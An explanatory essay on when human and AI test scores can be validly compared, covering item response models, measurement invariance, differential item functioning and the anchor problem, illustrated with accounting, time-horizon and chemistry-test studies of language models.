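# When test scores of people and AI systems can be validly compared

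## What is being compared when people and AI systems take the same test

Developers and outside evaluators routinely compare AI systems with people by giving both the same test and placing the results on one scale. The test might be an entrance exam, a set of accounting problems or a batch of programming tasks, and they report whether the model scored above or below the people. Whether the scale means the same thing for both is a question for psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and traits with tests. Since before AI, researchers in that field have had to check whether a test works the same way for different groups, such as native and non-native speakers of its language.

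An *item* is one question or task in a test. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items that researchers use to score AI systems.

Two statements from the autumn of 2026 illustrate the usual forms of this comparison. In October, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reported that leading AI models now beat junior accountants on well-defined accounting tasks of medium length. Barton works for Mercor, a company that hires professionals to build tests and data for AI developers. Twelve licensed accountants, with an average of about five and a half years of experience, each worked through four month-end closes, which involved searching a company's files for the right numbers and producing a table of results. They averaged about 37%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between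 half an hour and three hours.

The other statement came in November from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported fast gains by public models in the abilities that matter for AI research and development. METR measures these abilities by *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is not the time for which a model can work unattended, and that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

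Mercor's statement compares two scores directly. A time horizon measures a model's performance by how long tasks take people, and it can be high even if the model doesn't outperform anyone. Both comparisons still depend on how people performed on the tasks.

### How human exams and human units came into AI testing

Early benchmarks were not presented as measures of a human trait. The people who assembled MNIST and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images, called them datasets or databases. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing against the use of human tests on AI, trace how the wording later changed. In 2020 the creators of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of school and professional subjects, wrote that it measured knowledge a model had picked up in training. The paper introducing its successor, MMLU-Pro, described MMLU and similar benchmarks as measures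 of "general intelligence", which their creators had never claimed.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included a table comparing the model's results with the distribution of human scores on the SAT and GRE (admission tests for American colleges and graduate schools), the LSAT (for law schools) and other exams. The reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3 had similar tables. Fauss (2025), in *How Do We Evaluate Large Language Models?*, points out that benchmarks used to measure how well a tool did the job it was built for, such as sorting images, but a language model has no single job. An exam score at least has a meaning the public already knows, which is part of its appeal. Fauss, who works at the testing organisation ETS, doubts that the score means the same thing for a language model.

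Human units are also useful for forecasting. Benchmark percentages stop at 100, models keep reaching the top of new benchmarks, and a 60% on one benchmark can't be compared with a 60% on the next. Hours of human work have no ceiling, and most people have some idea of what a five-hour task is like. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credits the time horizon with putting AI capabilities into units that people can interpret. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considers it the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive, and uses it to state forecasts. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, a new model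 had reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, thought the forecast was much too cautious. Although the unit is easy to understand, horizons are hard to measure precisely, and the 95% interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

### Three claims that a score can support

"The model beat the accountants" can mean at least three things.

1. *The item claim*: on these items, the model got more right.
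2. *The ability claim*: the model has more of the ability that the items measure.
3. *The work claim*: the model will do better at work that needs the ability.

People move from claims about test scores to claims about knowledge or job performance without noticing, partly because doing so is often harmless when the test-takers are human. Someone who gets more questions right on a good accounting exam usually knows more accounting and will usually do better in an accounting office.

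The item claim is the easiest to support because it only records what happened, given fair conditions and sound scoring. METR, for example, generally gives its human testers the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. In Mercor's study, the accountants had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company whose books they were closing, which made the tasks harder than the same work in an office. The scoring was also severe, because requirements built on one another and a single overlooked number could ruin a result. One of the people who wrote the tasks told Mercor that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results." These facts don't make the item claim false, but they limit it to accountants working alone under that scoring rule.

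Sometimes an AI system is compared with finished human work rather than with people taking the test. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reported that the model beat the expert on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. The "expert" was one finished reference program per task. The model started from an existing program and had up to 12 hours to improve it before hidden test cases determined the score. The result supports the claim that the model's programs scored higher than the reference programs. To say that the model outdid the experts, one would also want to know how long they spent and whether they were trying for the highest score. Since each system had only one run per task, the count could also shift somewhat in another round.

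A claim that a model got certain items right is always about the model in a particular setup. Fauss notes that a result depends on how somebody used the model as well as on which model it was, which is why people keep arguing about whether another prompt would have done better. Contamination occurs when benchmark items appear in the training data. A model that has seen the answers still got the items right, but its score no longer supports a claim about its ability.

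The work claim has to be tested against evidence from work. Barton does not make that claim. The tasks drew on searching through files, attention to detail and following instructions closely, which models do best, and left out talking to clients and working out what to ask. For people, testers support a work claim with what they call predictive evidence. SAT scores, for instance, correlate well with later academic success. Fauss points out that a model with a top SAT score will not enrol in college, and a correlation found among students tells us little about models until somebody looks for it among models.

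Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard they hold staff to. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, and none met the employee standard. METR's November update included a similar result. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. These tasks came from two small research organisations and were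 graded by the people who normally do them, so the results hardly settle what models can do in work generally. But they show that leading a benchmark does not establish that a model can do the work.

The work claim can also hold without the ability claim. Fauss gives the example of a company that uses a language model for customer service and tests each new model before deploying it, adding items over time from cases that earlier models mishandled. If the test predicts how well a model serves customers, the company can rely on it without deciding whether the model has the same ability as a good human agent. Most public comparisons have no such record of results, so they depend on the ability claim to link scores to work. The argument is that a model that scored higher has more of the ability and will therefore do better wherever the ability counts.

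### Ability and difficulty in one formula

A test's *construct* is the ability or trait it is designed to measure, such as chemistry knowledge or reading comprehension. A test-taker's *ability* is that person's or model's level on the construct. Testers can't observe ability directly and must infer it from answers, so they want items on which success depends almost entirely on the construct. In Fauss's example, an algebra problem about tennis shouldn't require knowledge of the game's rules or be solvable with that knowledge alone.

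Mercor's result has at least two possible explanations. The accountants may have scored 37% because the tasks needed more accounting knowledge than they had, or because they knew the accounting but missed a figure in a large set of files. The same scores could therefore mean that the model is ahead in accounting or that it is ahead mostly in stamina and searching.

Item response models give testers a way to be exact about this. The simplest of them has one number for each test-taker and one for each item:

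P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the chance of success is one half. That fixes the meaning of *difficulty*: it is the ability level at which a test-taker has an even chance on the item. Take a test-taker of ability 1 and an item of difficulty 2. The difference is −1, so the chance is 1/(1 + 2.718), or about 27%. For a test of four items, the formula gives these chances:

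| Item difficulty | Test-taker of ability 0 | Test-taker of ability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 95% |
| −1 | 73% | 88% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% |
| Expected number right | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Testers work backwards from which items each test-taker got right to estimate the abilities and difficulties that best account for the answers. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change nothing, which means the scale has no natural zero. If people and models answer the same items, those items can put both groups on the same scale, but only on the assumption that each item has the same difficulty for both.

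METR's time horizon is defined similarly. It uses the time people take to complete a task in place of the task's difficulty, and the horizon is the time at which a model's fitted chance of success is one half.

### What a total score leaves out

Most reports of AI performance give a total or an average. Under the formula above, this loses no information needed to estimate ability, because two test-takers with the same number right get the same estimate, whichever items they passed. For example, if one test-taker passes only the two easiest items in the table and another passes only the two hardest, the best estimate of ability is 0 for both.

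For any given test-taker, though, the formula makes the first pattern about 400 times (exp(6)) as likely as the second. (The 6 is the summed difficulty of the two hard items, 3, minus that of the two easy ones, −3. Ability cancels out.) A single person with the second pattern may have been lucky, or may have misread two simple questions. If a whole group of test-takers keeps producing it, the difficulties are wrong for that group and the estimate of 0 does not mean the same for them as for everyone else, a difference that cannot be detected from the total scores.

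An average also weights subjects by their number of questions, and nobody chose those weights on purpose. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that got 90% right in law and 50% in chemistry would beat a rival that got 80% in law and 90% in chemistry, by 84% to 81% over the two subjects together, despite being 40 points behind in chemistry. Reading the average as a measure of general knowledge means accepting that law counts almost six times as much as chemistry.

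Tasks that take people similar amounts of time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system. In METR's data, an agent running OpenAI's model GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeded on average half the time on tasks that take an expert about that long. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, and its results varied from run to run only on the rest. The 50% is therefore an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one.

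Sühr and colleagues argue that a test score need not mean anything outside the population the test was developed for, because test developers write items for that population, try them out on a sample from it and revise them. They compare a model taking a human test to a robot arm wearing a heart-rate monitor, which may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. The comparison seems apt for personality questionnaires but less so for chemistry tests. A model does answer chemistry questions, and being able to answer them is a large part of what people mean by knowing chemistry. The narrower open question for chemistry is whether success on these particular items goes along with command of the rest of the subject in models as it does in students. Fauss gives a reason to doubt that it does. Designers of a critical thinking test may allow for weak readers but will assume that everyone can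 count, and those expectations may need reversing for language models.

The formula cannot represent such a reversal because it gives each item a single difficulty, the same for an accountant as for Claude Opus 5. It therefore assumes what psychometricians call *measurement invariance*, which means that test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of giving each response, whichever group they belong to.

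## Measurement invariance and how it is tested

Psychometricians developed the idea of measurement invariance to compare groups of people, such as speakers of English and Spanish. The psychologist Gideon Mellenbergh introduced the usual definition in 1989, and Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, built a general theory on it:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), for all x, w and v

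Here x stands for the answers, w for ability and v for the test-taker's group. F is the probability distribution of the answers, and the bar means "given". In words, if we already know a test-taker's ability, learning their group should not change our prediction of their answers.

If 60% of the people at some level of accounting ability get an item right, 60% of the models at that level should too. Psychometricians call a violation of this condition *differential item functioning* (DIF).

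DIF is the gap between groups that remains when test-takers have equal ability, not a gap in average scores. Models may get more accounting items right because they know more accounting, in which case the test is working as intended. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *Different Kinds of DIF* (2002), call a gap that comes from ability *impact*. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* treats invariance as a claim about causes. In those terms, invariance requires that the group affect answers only through ability. An item that leaked into a model's training data violates this requirement.

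### Equal abilities, unequal scores

Imagine a test with two types of item. People find type A easy (difficulty −1) and type B hard (difficulty +1). For models it is the other way round. Everyone, person or model, has ability 0. The formula for the simplest item response model then gives these results:

| | Chance on a type A item | Chance on a type B item | Expected score, five of each | Expected score, eight A and two B |
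|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 27% | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Models | 27% | 73% | 5.0 | 3.6 |

People and models tie on the ten-item test with five items of each type. On the test with eight A items and two B items, people score much higher, although neither group's ability has changed. With eight B items and two A items, models would score higher by the same margin. A tester who assumed that each item was as difficult for models as for people would interpret the models' score of 3.6 on the test with eight A items as an ability of about −1.3.

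The tie on the balanced test comes from two large biases that cancel, and this can happen with real tests. Borsboom, in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?* (2006), discusses five analyses of the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of cognitive functioning, given to patients in English or Spanish. All five found DIF on the same four items. Naming the season, the state and the city was easier for English speakers. Spanish speakers had an easier time repeating the phrase "no ifs, ands, or buts", whose literal translation is much easier to say. Over the whole test, the biases almost exactly cancelled. Borsboom warns that deleting the worst items from such a test can make the total score more biased, since the remaining biases may no longer cancel.

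### Levels of invariance

Researchers rarely test the full definition directly. They usually check a series of weaker conditions, using a linear model for items with graded scores:

item score = intercept + loading × ability + residual

The *loading* is how many points one more unit of ability adds. The *intercept* is the expected score at ability zero, and the *residual* is everything else that affects the answer, including luck. Each level in the table keeps the requirements of the levels above it.

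| Level | What must match between the groups | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which ability | No comparison of amounts, only the claim that the answers have the same structure |
| Metric | Loadings | Comparing differences within one group with differences within the other |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Comparing the groups' average abilities |
| Strict | Variances of the residuals | Treating test-takers of equal ability alike when a cut-off score decides |

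Suppose an essay score rises by two points per unit of ability for both people and models, but graders give every model three extra points for polished prose. The loadings are then equal, but the intercepts differ. Two models that score four points apart differ by two units of ability, just as two people would. But a model that scores three points above a person may have no more ability than that person. *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups*, a study of how such mismatches affect total scores, found that unequal intercepts substantially distorted the difference between groups, while unequal loadings distorted it only slightly.

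Most benchmark items are right or wrong, with no graded score. For these, difficulty plays the part of the intercept, and *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, plays the part of the loading. The two-parameter model includes both:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

Residuals also matter more when items are scored right or wrong. In Meredith's model, each answer has a hidden graded score behind it, and the answer is right when that score passes a threshold. If a test-taker's hidden score averages one point above the threshold and the residual is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the chance of success is 84%. With a standard deviation of two points, the chance falls to 69%, even though ability and threshold are the same. Under Meredith's assumptions, right/wrong items therefore have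 the same response curves in every group only if strict invariance holds for the hidden scores.

Researchers disagree about which level of invariance in the table is needed. Many consider scalar invariance sufficient in practice, but Wu, Li and Zumbo call strict invariance a necessary condition for comparing constructs across groups. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) showed in *Does strict invariance matter?* that many researchers were only partly right to believe that scalar invariance supports the same comparisons of averages for right/wrong and other ordered answers as it does for graded scores.

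### Ranking individuals from different groups

All these levels concern the scores expected at a given ability. Someone who compares one model with one accountant must instead infer their abilities from their scores. This inference requires that two test-takers with the same total score have the same expected ability, whichever groups they come from. Sočan (2026) calls this condition *person comparison invariance* in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*.

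Scalar invariance does not guarantee this, because every score is a mixture of ability and luck. When a member of a strong group and a member of a weak group both score 70%, the one from the weak group more probably had good luck, so the best estimate of that person's ability is lower. Sočan derives the size of the discrepancy for linear models with scalar invariance. With people as the reference group, and their average ability set to zero, it is

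difference in expected ability = κ(1 − ω₁) + (ω₁ − ω₀)C

where κ is the models' average ability and C is the shared score, expressed as a distance from the people's average on the ability scale. The two omegas, ω₁ for models and ω₀ for people, are the proportions of the variation in total scores that come from ability. The difference is zero at every score only if the groups have equal average abilities and equal omegas.

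Among people, this difference is usually small. If one group averages half a standard deviation higher and both omegas are 0.8, the difference is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations. Sočan tentatively treats anything under 0.2 as negligible. In a reanalysis of a ten-item resilience questionnaire, the difference between more and less educated respondents passed that limit only among people scoring 12 or lower out of 40. The gap in average scores between people and models can be much larger. If models averaged three standard deviations higher, the same omegas would give a difference of 0.6. A longer or better test with omegas of 0.95 would reduce it to 0.15.

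### Testing one item at a time

Ability can't be observed directly, so a DIF test matches people and models on something else, usually their scores. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski et al., 2026) uses two standard methods to compare students with chatbots. For each item, it matches test-takers on the *rest score*, the number of other items they answered correctly, so that their answers to the item being studied don't affect the matching.

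The Mantel-Haenszel method works as follows:

1. Sort test-takers into bands by rest score, dropping any range that only one group reaches.
2. In each band, count the people who got the item right (A) and wrong (B), the models that got it right (C) and wrong (D), and the total (N).
3. Add up over the bands to get a common odds ratio: α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N).

The *odds* of success are the number right divided by the number wrong. An α of 1 means that people and models with similar rest scores have the same odds. Above 1, the item favours people, and below 1 it favours models. These made-up counts are for one item, with 300 people and 300 models:

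| Band | People right | People wrong | Models right | Models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rest scores | 120 | 120 | 10 | 20 |
| High rest scores | 48 | 12 | 180 | 90 |

Overall, 63% of the models and 56% of the people got the item right. But within each band, the people's odds of getting it right are twice the models' (1 against 0.5 in the low band and 4 against 2 in the high band), so α is 2. The models did better overall only because most of them were in the high band, and they should have done even better given their scores on the rest of the test.

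Guidelines from the testing organisation ETS classify DIF by the size of α. DIF is negligible if α is between 1/1.5 and 1.5, large if α is at least 2 or at most 1/2, and moderate otherwise. Zeinfeld and colleagues flagged an item if its DIF was at least moderate and a significance test gave a p-value below 0.05.

Logistic regression, the other method, puts all test-takers into one equation for the logarithm of the odds:

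log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

R is the rest score, and G is 0 for people and 1 for models. The tester fits the equation three times, first with β₀ and β₁ only, then adding β₂, then adding β₃. If adding β₂ improves the fit, the item favours one group by the same amount at every score, which is *uniform* DIF. If adding β₃ improves the fit further, the advantage depends on the score, and the DIF is *non-uniform*. Mellenbergh (1982) drew this distinction in *Contingency Table Models for Assessing Item Bias*.

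Suppose β₂ is −1 and β₃ is 0.1. The models' log-odds are then 0.5 lower than the people's at a rest score of 5, equal at 10, and 0.5 higher at 15. Because the Mantel-Haenszel method pools the score bands, these opposite differences can cancel and leave α close to 1. The regression will detect the pattern if there are enough test-takers.

Zeinfeld and colleagues used McFadden's R² as the effect size. It measures how much better an equation fits the answers than a constant chance of success would. They required R² to rise by at least 0.035 from the first equation to the last, and β₂ or β₃ to be significant.

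A minimum effect size is necessary because exact invariance almost never holds. Borsboom points out that an item's difficulties in the two groups would have to agree to infinitely many decimal places. With a large enough sample, a significance test will probably flag every item in every test. This is a practical danger with AI systems, since a developer can run a model thousands of times. No single threshold is correct, though, and the choice affects the result. The five analyses of the Mini-Mental State Examination applied different methods and criteria to the same data, and their results agreed on only nine of the 21 items.

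Zeinfeld and colleagues also checked how often their methods raised false alarms. They replaced the chatbots with a random sample of students, so that no real DIF remained, and repeated this 50 times for each test. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged many different items now and then. Logistic regression flagged nothing in any of the 50 rounds on a university entrance exam. On a chemistry test, it was unreliable mainly for three items whose scores hardly correlated with scores on the rest of the test. The check seems well worth copying, but it only shows how a method behaves when both groups are humans from the same population.

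### The anchor problem

All of this rests on the matching, and matching by score has a weakness that more data cannot cure. In the simplest item response model, the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. Add a constant c to the ability of every model, and add the same c to the difficulty of every item for models:

(ability + c) − (difficulty + c) = ability − difficulty

If a set of AI models had more ability but every item were harder for them by the same amount, their predicted answers would not change. Their answers alone therefore can't reveal whether something makes every item harder or easier for them by the same amount.

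In each row below, people have ability 0, and for them type A items have difficulty −1 and type B items have difficulty +1, as before. All three rows imply that models will get 27% of type A items and 73% of type B items right.

| Assumption | Models' ability | Type A difficulty for models | Type B difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and models have equal average ability | 0 | +1 | −1 |
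| Type B works the same way for both | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| Type A works the same way for both | −2 | −1 | −3 |

So the same answers are consistent with models being equal to people, far ahead of them or far behind. The answers do establish that the gap between the groups differs by four units between the two item types. The tester chooses how to divide those four units between A and B.

An *anchor item* is an item that the tester assumes works the same way in both groups, and this assumption fixes c. In *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993) compare mood ratings from Minnesota and China and explain that a common scale requires at least some of the items to be invariant. But a tester needs people and models to be on a common scale already to find out which items are invariant. The choice of anchors is therefore circular unless the tester has a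 reason for it from outside the data.

Matching on total scores is still a choice of anchor. It uses the whole test as the anchor, on the assumption that any biases roughly cancel. In the earlier test with eight A items and two B items, if people and models have equal ability, the people's odds of a correct answer are about seven times the models' on type A, and the models' odds are about seven times the people's on type B. Matching on total scores pairs a typical model with a person of ability about −1.3, so the people's advantage on type A appears to be only twofold, while the models' advantage on type B appears to be about 27-fold. If the test had only A items, matching would reveal no DIF, and the models would appear two units less able.

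Testers often try to improve the anchor by removing the flagged items, matching again on the remaining items, and repeating until the list stops changing. This works if most items are fair, but if most share a bias, the procedure tends to keep the biased items and remove the fair ones.

Borsboom and colleagues describe how a whole questionnaire could be biased without the tester noticing. They imagine measuring height with statements such as "I would do well on a basketball team." A woman of 5.8 feet may agree because she is tall compared with other women, while a man of the same height disagrees because he is comparing himself with men. The item is biased as a measure of height, but it works identically for men and women who are equally tall relative to their own sex. If every item were like this, none would stand out, and the tester would conclude that men and women are equally tall.

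The same can happen between people and models. A model that has memorised an entire benchmark may score higher on every item, which will look like ability. If having to search through files lowered the accountants' scores in Mercor's study by a similar amount on each task, no DIF test on those tasks could distinguish this effect from a lack of accounting knowledge. That would require other evidence, such as how much the accountants improve when they are given the relevant figures.

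When both groups are people, there are often decent reasons beyond the test data for choosing a particular question as an anchor. The question "What is the year?" passed in all five analyses of the Mini-Mental State Examination, and it is hard to see why it would be more difficult for a Spanish speaker than for an English speaker with the same cognitive functioning. It is much harder to name an exam question that must be equally difficult for a student and a language model of equal ability.

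### What counts as the population of models

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference between groups, so testing for it requires a sample of models as well as a sample of people. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ask whether a language model is an individual or a population. GPT-4 might be one test-taker whose answers vary a little, or each run might be a new test-taker drawn from a distribution.

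Zeinfeld and colleagues ran each of six chatbots 20 times and treated the runs as 120 "artificial students". This is convenient, but runs of the same chatbot are hardly independent. A standard formula for clustered samples gives the equivalent number of independent test-takers as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per chatbot and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same chatbot. If that correlation is 0.5, the 120 runs are equivalent to about 11 independent test-takers, and if it is 0.9, to fewer than seven. A significance test that treats all 120 as independent will therefore greatly understate the uncertainty in its results.

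Repeated runs also undermine the matching. If every run of a model has the same ability, the runs' scores differ only by luck, and a tester who matches on score will pair a lucky run with a more able person. In Sočan's formula, ω is zero among those runs. The best estimate of ability is the model's average over many runs.

Sometimes a model's answers vary too little to test for invariance. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a personality questionnaire without a role to play, most items got the same answer every time, even at higher *temperature*, the setting that makes a model's output more random. They therefore couldn't do the usual analysis of which items go together. They got variation by telling the models to answer as 100 different fictional people, but it is unclear how such role-play affects a test's validity, even with human test-takers. Role-play would also be a problem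 in a test of ability, because a model told to play a weak student might score below its ability.

The alternative is to count each model once. This leaves far fewer test-takers, and many of them are versions of one another or were trained on much the same text. There is also no settled list of models to sample from. In the study by Zeinfeld and colleagues, scores fell into two clusters, one for older chatbots and one for newer ones, and an average over both describes neither very well. Meredith notes that invariance between men and women does not imply invariance between age groups within each sex. By the same reasoning, items that work the same way for people and last year's models may not work the same way for people and this year's models.

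Results from a single model can't show what is typical of models and what is peculiar to that one, just as testing one student 20 times can't show that geometry is easy for students in general. The results can still be useful if the question is only about that model, as it usually is in developers' announcements, but they then describe one test-taker's strengths and weaknesses. Evidence of differential item functioning (DIF) between people and models in general would have to come from many different models.

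### How much a failure of invariance matters

Exact invariance almost never holds, so psychometricians disagree about when to worry. Borsboom argues that this depends on what the scores are for. Ranking test-takers within one group may not require invariance between groups. For example, if graders give every model the same three extra points, the models' order stays the same. But the order can change if the bias varies within the group. Borsboom suspects that answers to "What state are we in?" depend partly on education, which varies within the English-speaking and Spanish-speaking groups as well as between them, so the question can distort the ranking within each group. Likewise, if some models have seen a leaked benchmark and others have not, even the ranking of models is unreliable.

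Decisions about individuals need the most care, because a biased test can misdiagnose a patient even when its biases cancel out in a group's average. Borsboom regards invariance as a necessary condition for fair selection. A company that used one test to choose between a model and a human applicant would be making such a decision about an individual, but it could avoid the problem by checking directly how well each does the job.

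In cross-cultural research, Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that tests of invariance are inconclusive for comparing values across countries and that failures have little consequence. One of their arguments was that a score can be an index that researchers build from chosen parts, with no hidden trait behind the answers. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) replied that Welzel and colleagues had not justified this view of values and that several of their key arguments were conceptually and statistically wrong. For benchmarks, the index view is sometimes reasonable. If a firm lists the hundred tasks it needs done, the number completed matters to the firm whether or not the tasks measure one ability. But such a score supports only a claim about those tasks, and invariance becomes relevant again once the firm uses the score to infer something about other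 tasks.

In a further reply, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and colleagues argued that non-invariance can arise arithmetically when group averages differ greatly on scales with a fixed top and bottom. This matters when AI systems score close to 100%. Suppose 40% of people answer one item correctly and 60% answer another correctly. With the same item difficulties, the simplest item response model predicts about 96% and 98% for a group whose ability is 3.5 units higher. The gap shrinks from 20 points to about two, which would count as a failure of invariance under a linear model. This is a good reason to use logistic models for right/wrong items, but it gives no reason to expect real DIF to be harmless.

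Bratt argues in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of total scores. Borsboom takes a similar view of group averages, holding that the size of the bias matters only relative to the size of the difference being studied. A bias of two points hardly matters when the groups are 40 points apart, but it could account for most of the gap when they are three points apart.

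By this reasoning, a small bias would not account for Mercor's gap of 37% against 100%. But the argument requires an estimate of the bias, and DIF tests can estimate only the part that differs from item to item. The part common to all items can't be estimated without justifying an anchor or varying the test conditions.

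## Direct tests of invariance between people and language models

Zeinfeld and colleagues believe their study was the first to run DIF tests on chatbots' answers. Researchers had already applied item response models to chatbots, but mainly to catch cheating. Sorenson and Hanson (2024) used Rasch analysis, which fits the simplest item response model, to identify chatbot use on multiple-choice chemistry exams, and Strugatski and Alexandron (2025) used item response theory to tell AI answers from human ones. Such detection relies on a failure of invariance. If every item were as difficult for a chatbot as for a student, a chatbot's answer sheet would look like any other sheet with the same score.

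The DIF study used two tests. One was a 22-item multiple-choice chemistry test that 931 high-school students took to prepare for their final exam. The other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, with over 4,800 test-takers. The six chatbots were an older and a newer model from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each received the whole test as a PDF, including figures, and had to return a list of final answers. Each chatbot had 20 runs, all in separate sessions, and skipped items counted as wrong.

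### Similar averages, different items

On the chemistry test, the students averaged 71% and the chatbots 76%. Judging by the averages, one would take the chatbots for slightly better students. The success rates on single items look nothing like that. Eight of the 22 items are in this table, along with the group that each DIF method reported as having the advantage:

| Item | Students | Chatbots | Advantage by logistic regression | Advantage by Mantel-Haenszel |
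|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Students | Chatbots |
| 7 | 97% | 67% | Students | Chatbots |
| 15 | 78% | 36% | Students | Chatbots |
| 22 | 66% | 24% | Students | Chatbots |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Chatbots | Students |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Chatbots | Students |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | Chatbots | Students |
| 20 | 55% | 100% | Not flagged | Not flagged |

Across the whole test, the rank correlation between students' and chatbots' success rates on the items is about 0.05. It would be 1 if the items had the same order of difficulty for both groups, and 0 if the two orders were unrelated. Item 7 tied for easiest among students, but the chatbots missed it a third of the time. Nearly half of the students missed item 20, but every chatbot run got it right. Item 22 was the hardest for chatbots, though two thirds of the students answered it correctly.

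With only 22 items, this correlation is imprecise. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 0.5, which rules out close agreement, but students' success rates might still help predict chatbots' success rates on other chemistry items.

The near-tie in the averages depends on the mix of items. On the eight items where students did better, they averaged 81% and the chatbots 52%. On the other 14, the students averaged 66% and the chatbots 90%. Sorting the items by outcome maximizes this contrast, but a test developer who favored one kind of item could have produced a test on which either group scored clearly higher.

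The anchor problem is just as bad with these real data as it was with the invented ones. Suppose that item 17 works the same way for both groups. The chatbots' 98% against the students' 48% then puts the chatbots about 3.9 units ahead in ability. With item 7 as the anchor, they are about 2.7 units behind. (Both figures treat each group as if its members all had the same ability, so they are rough.)

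### Two methods with opposite answers

Logistic regression flagged ten items on each test. On the chemistry test, four of these favoured chatbots (12, 16, 17 and 19) and six favoured students (5, 6, 7, 14, 15 and 22). On the entrance exam, six favoured chatbots and four favoured people. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry items and 29 of the 40 exam items, including all 20 that logistic regression had flagged. In the Mantel-Haenszel results, however, each of those 20 items favoured the opposite group.

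Zeinfeld and colleagues attribute the disagreement to noise in the Mantel-Haenszel method and prefer logistic regression. They also cite chemistry items 6 and 7 as cases where the chatbots had an advantage even though the students' raw scores were higher.

The chemistry success rates suggest a more mundane explanation, that the direction of the DIF results was reversed. The eight items with a supposed chatbot advantage in the Mantel-Haenszel analysis are exactly the eight on which the chatbots scored lower than the students. The nine with a supposed chatbot disadvantage are all items on which the chatbots scored higher. A DIF result can run against the raw difference, but only if the groups differ a good deal on the rest of the test. Here the difference is small and in the wrong direction. On item 22, the chatbots got 24% and the students 66%, while on the other 21 items the chatbots averaged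 79% and the students 72%. It is hard to see how the chatbots could have an advantage on an item where they did far worse, when they did better on the rest of the test.

Swapping the two groups somewhere in the calculation, or inverting the odds ratio, would produce this pattern. If so, the two methods agree on the direction of all 20 items, which strengthens the main finding. The paper does not give success rates for the entrance exam's items, so the same check is impossible there, but ten reversals out of ten suggest the same cause.

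The placebo tests, which used students in place of the chatbots, could not have revealed a reversed sign, because they counted flags in either direction and there was no correct direction between two groups of students. Their results are also more favorable to the Mantel-Haenszel method than Zeinfeld and colleagues conclude. Over 50 rounds, it raised 67 false flags in 2,000 chances on the entrance exam and 28 in 1,100 on the chemistry test, or about 3%, which is below the 5% that its significance threshold allows. Logistic regression did worse on three chemistry items, falsely flagging each in at least 16% of rounds. One of them, item 5, is on its list of ten, though Zeinfeld and colleagues' final procedure would drop it.

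Neither method flagged item 20, which has one of the largest gaps on the test. No chatbot run got the item wrong, so its Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is zero. The effect-size categories use the logarithm of that ratio, which is undefined at zero. Logistic regression has a similar problem, because its estimate of the chatbots' advantage grows without limit. These problems may be why the item wasn't flagged, but whatever the reason, the absence of a flag doesn't show that an item is invariant.

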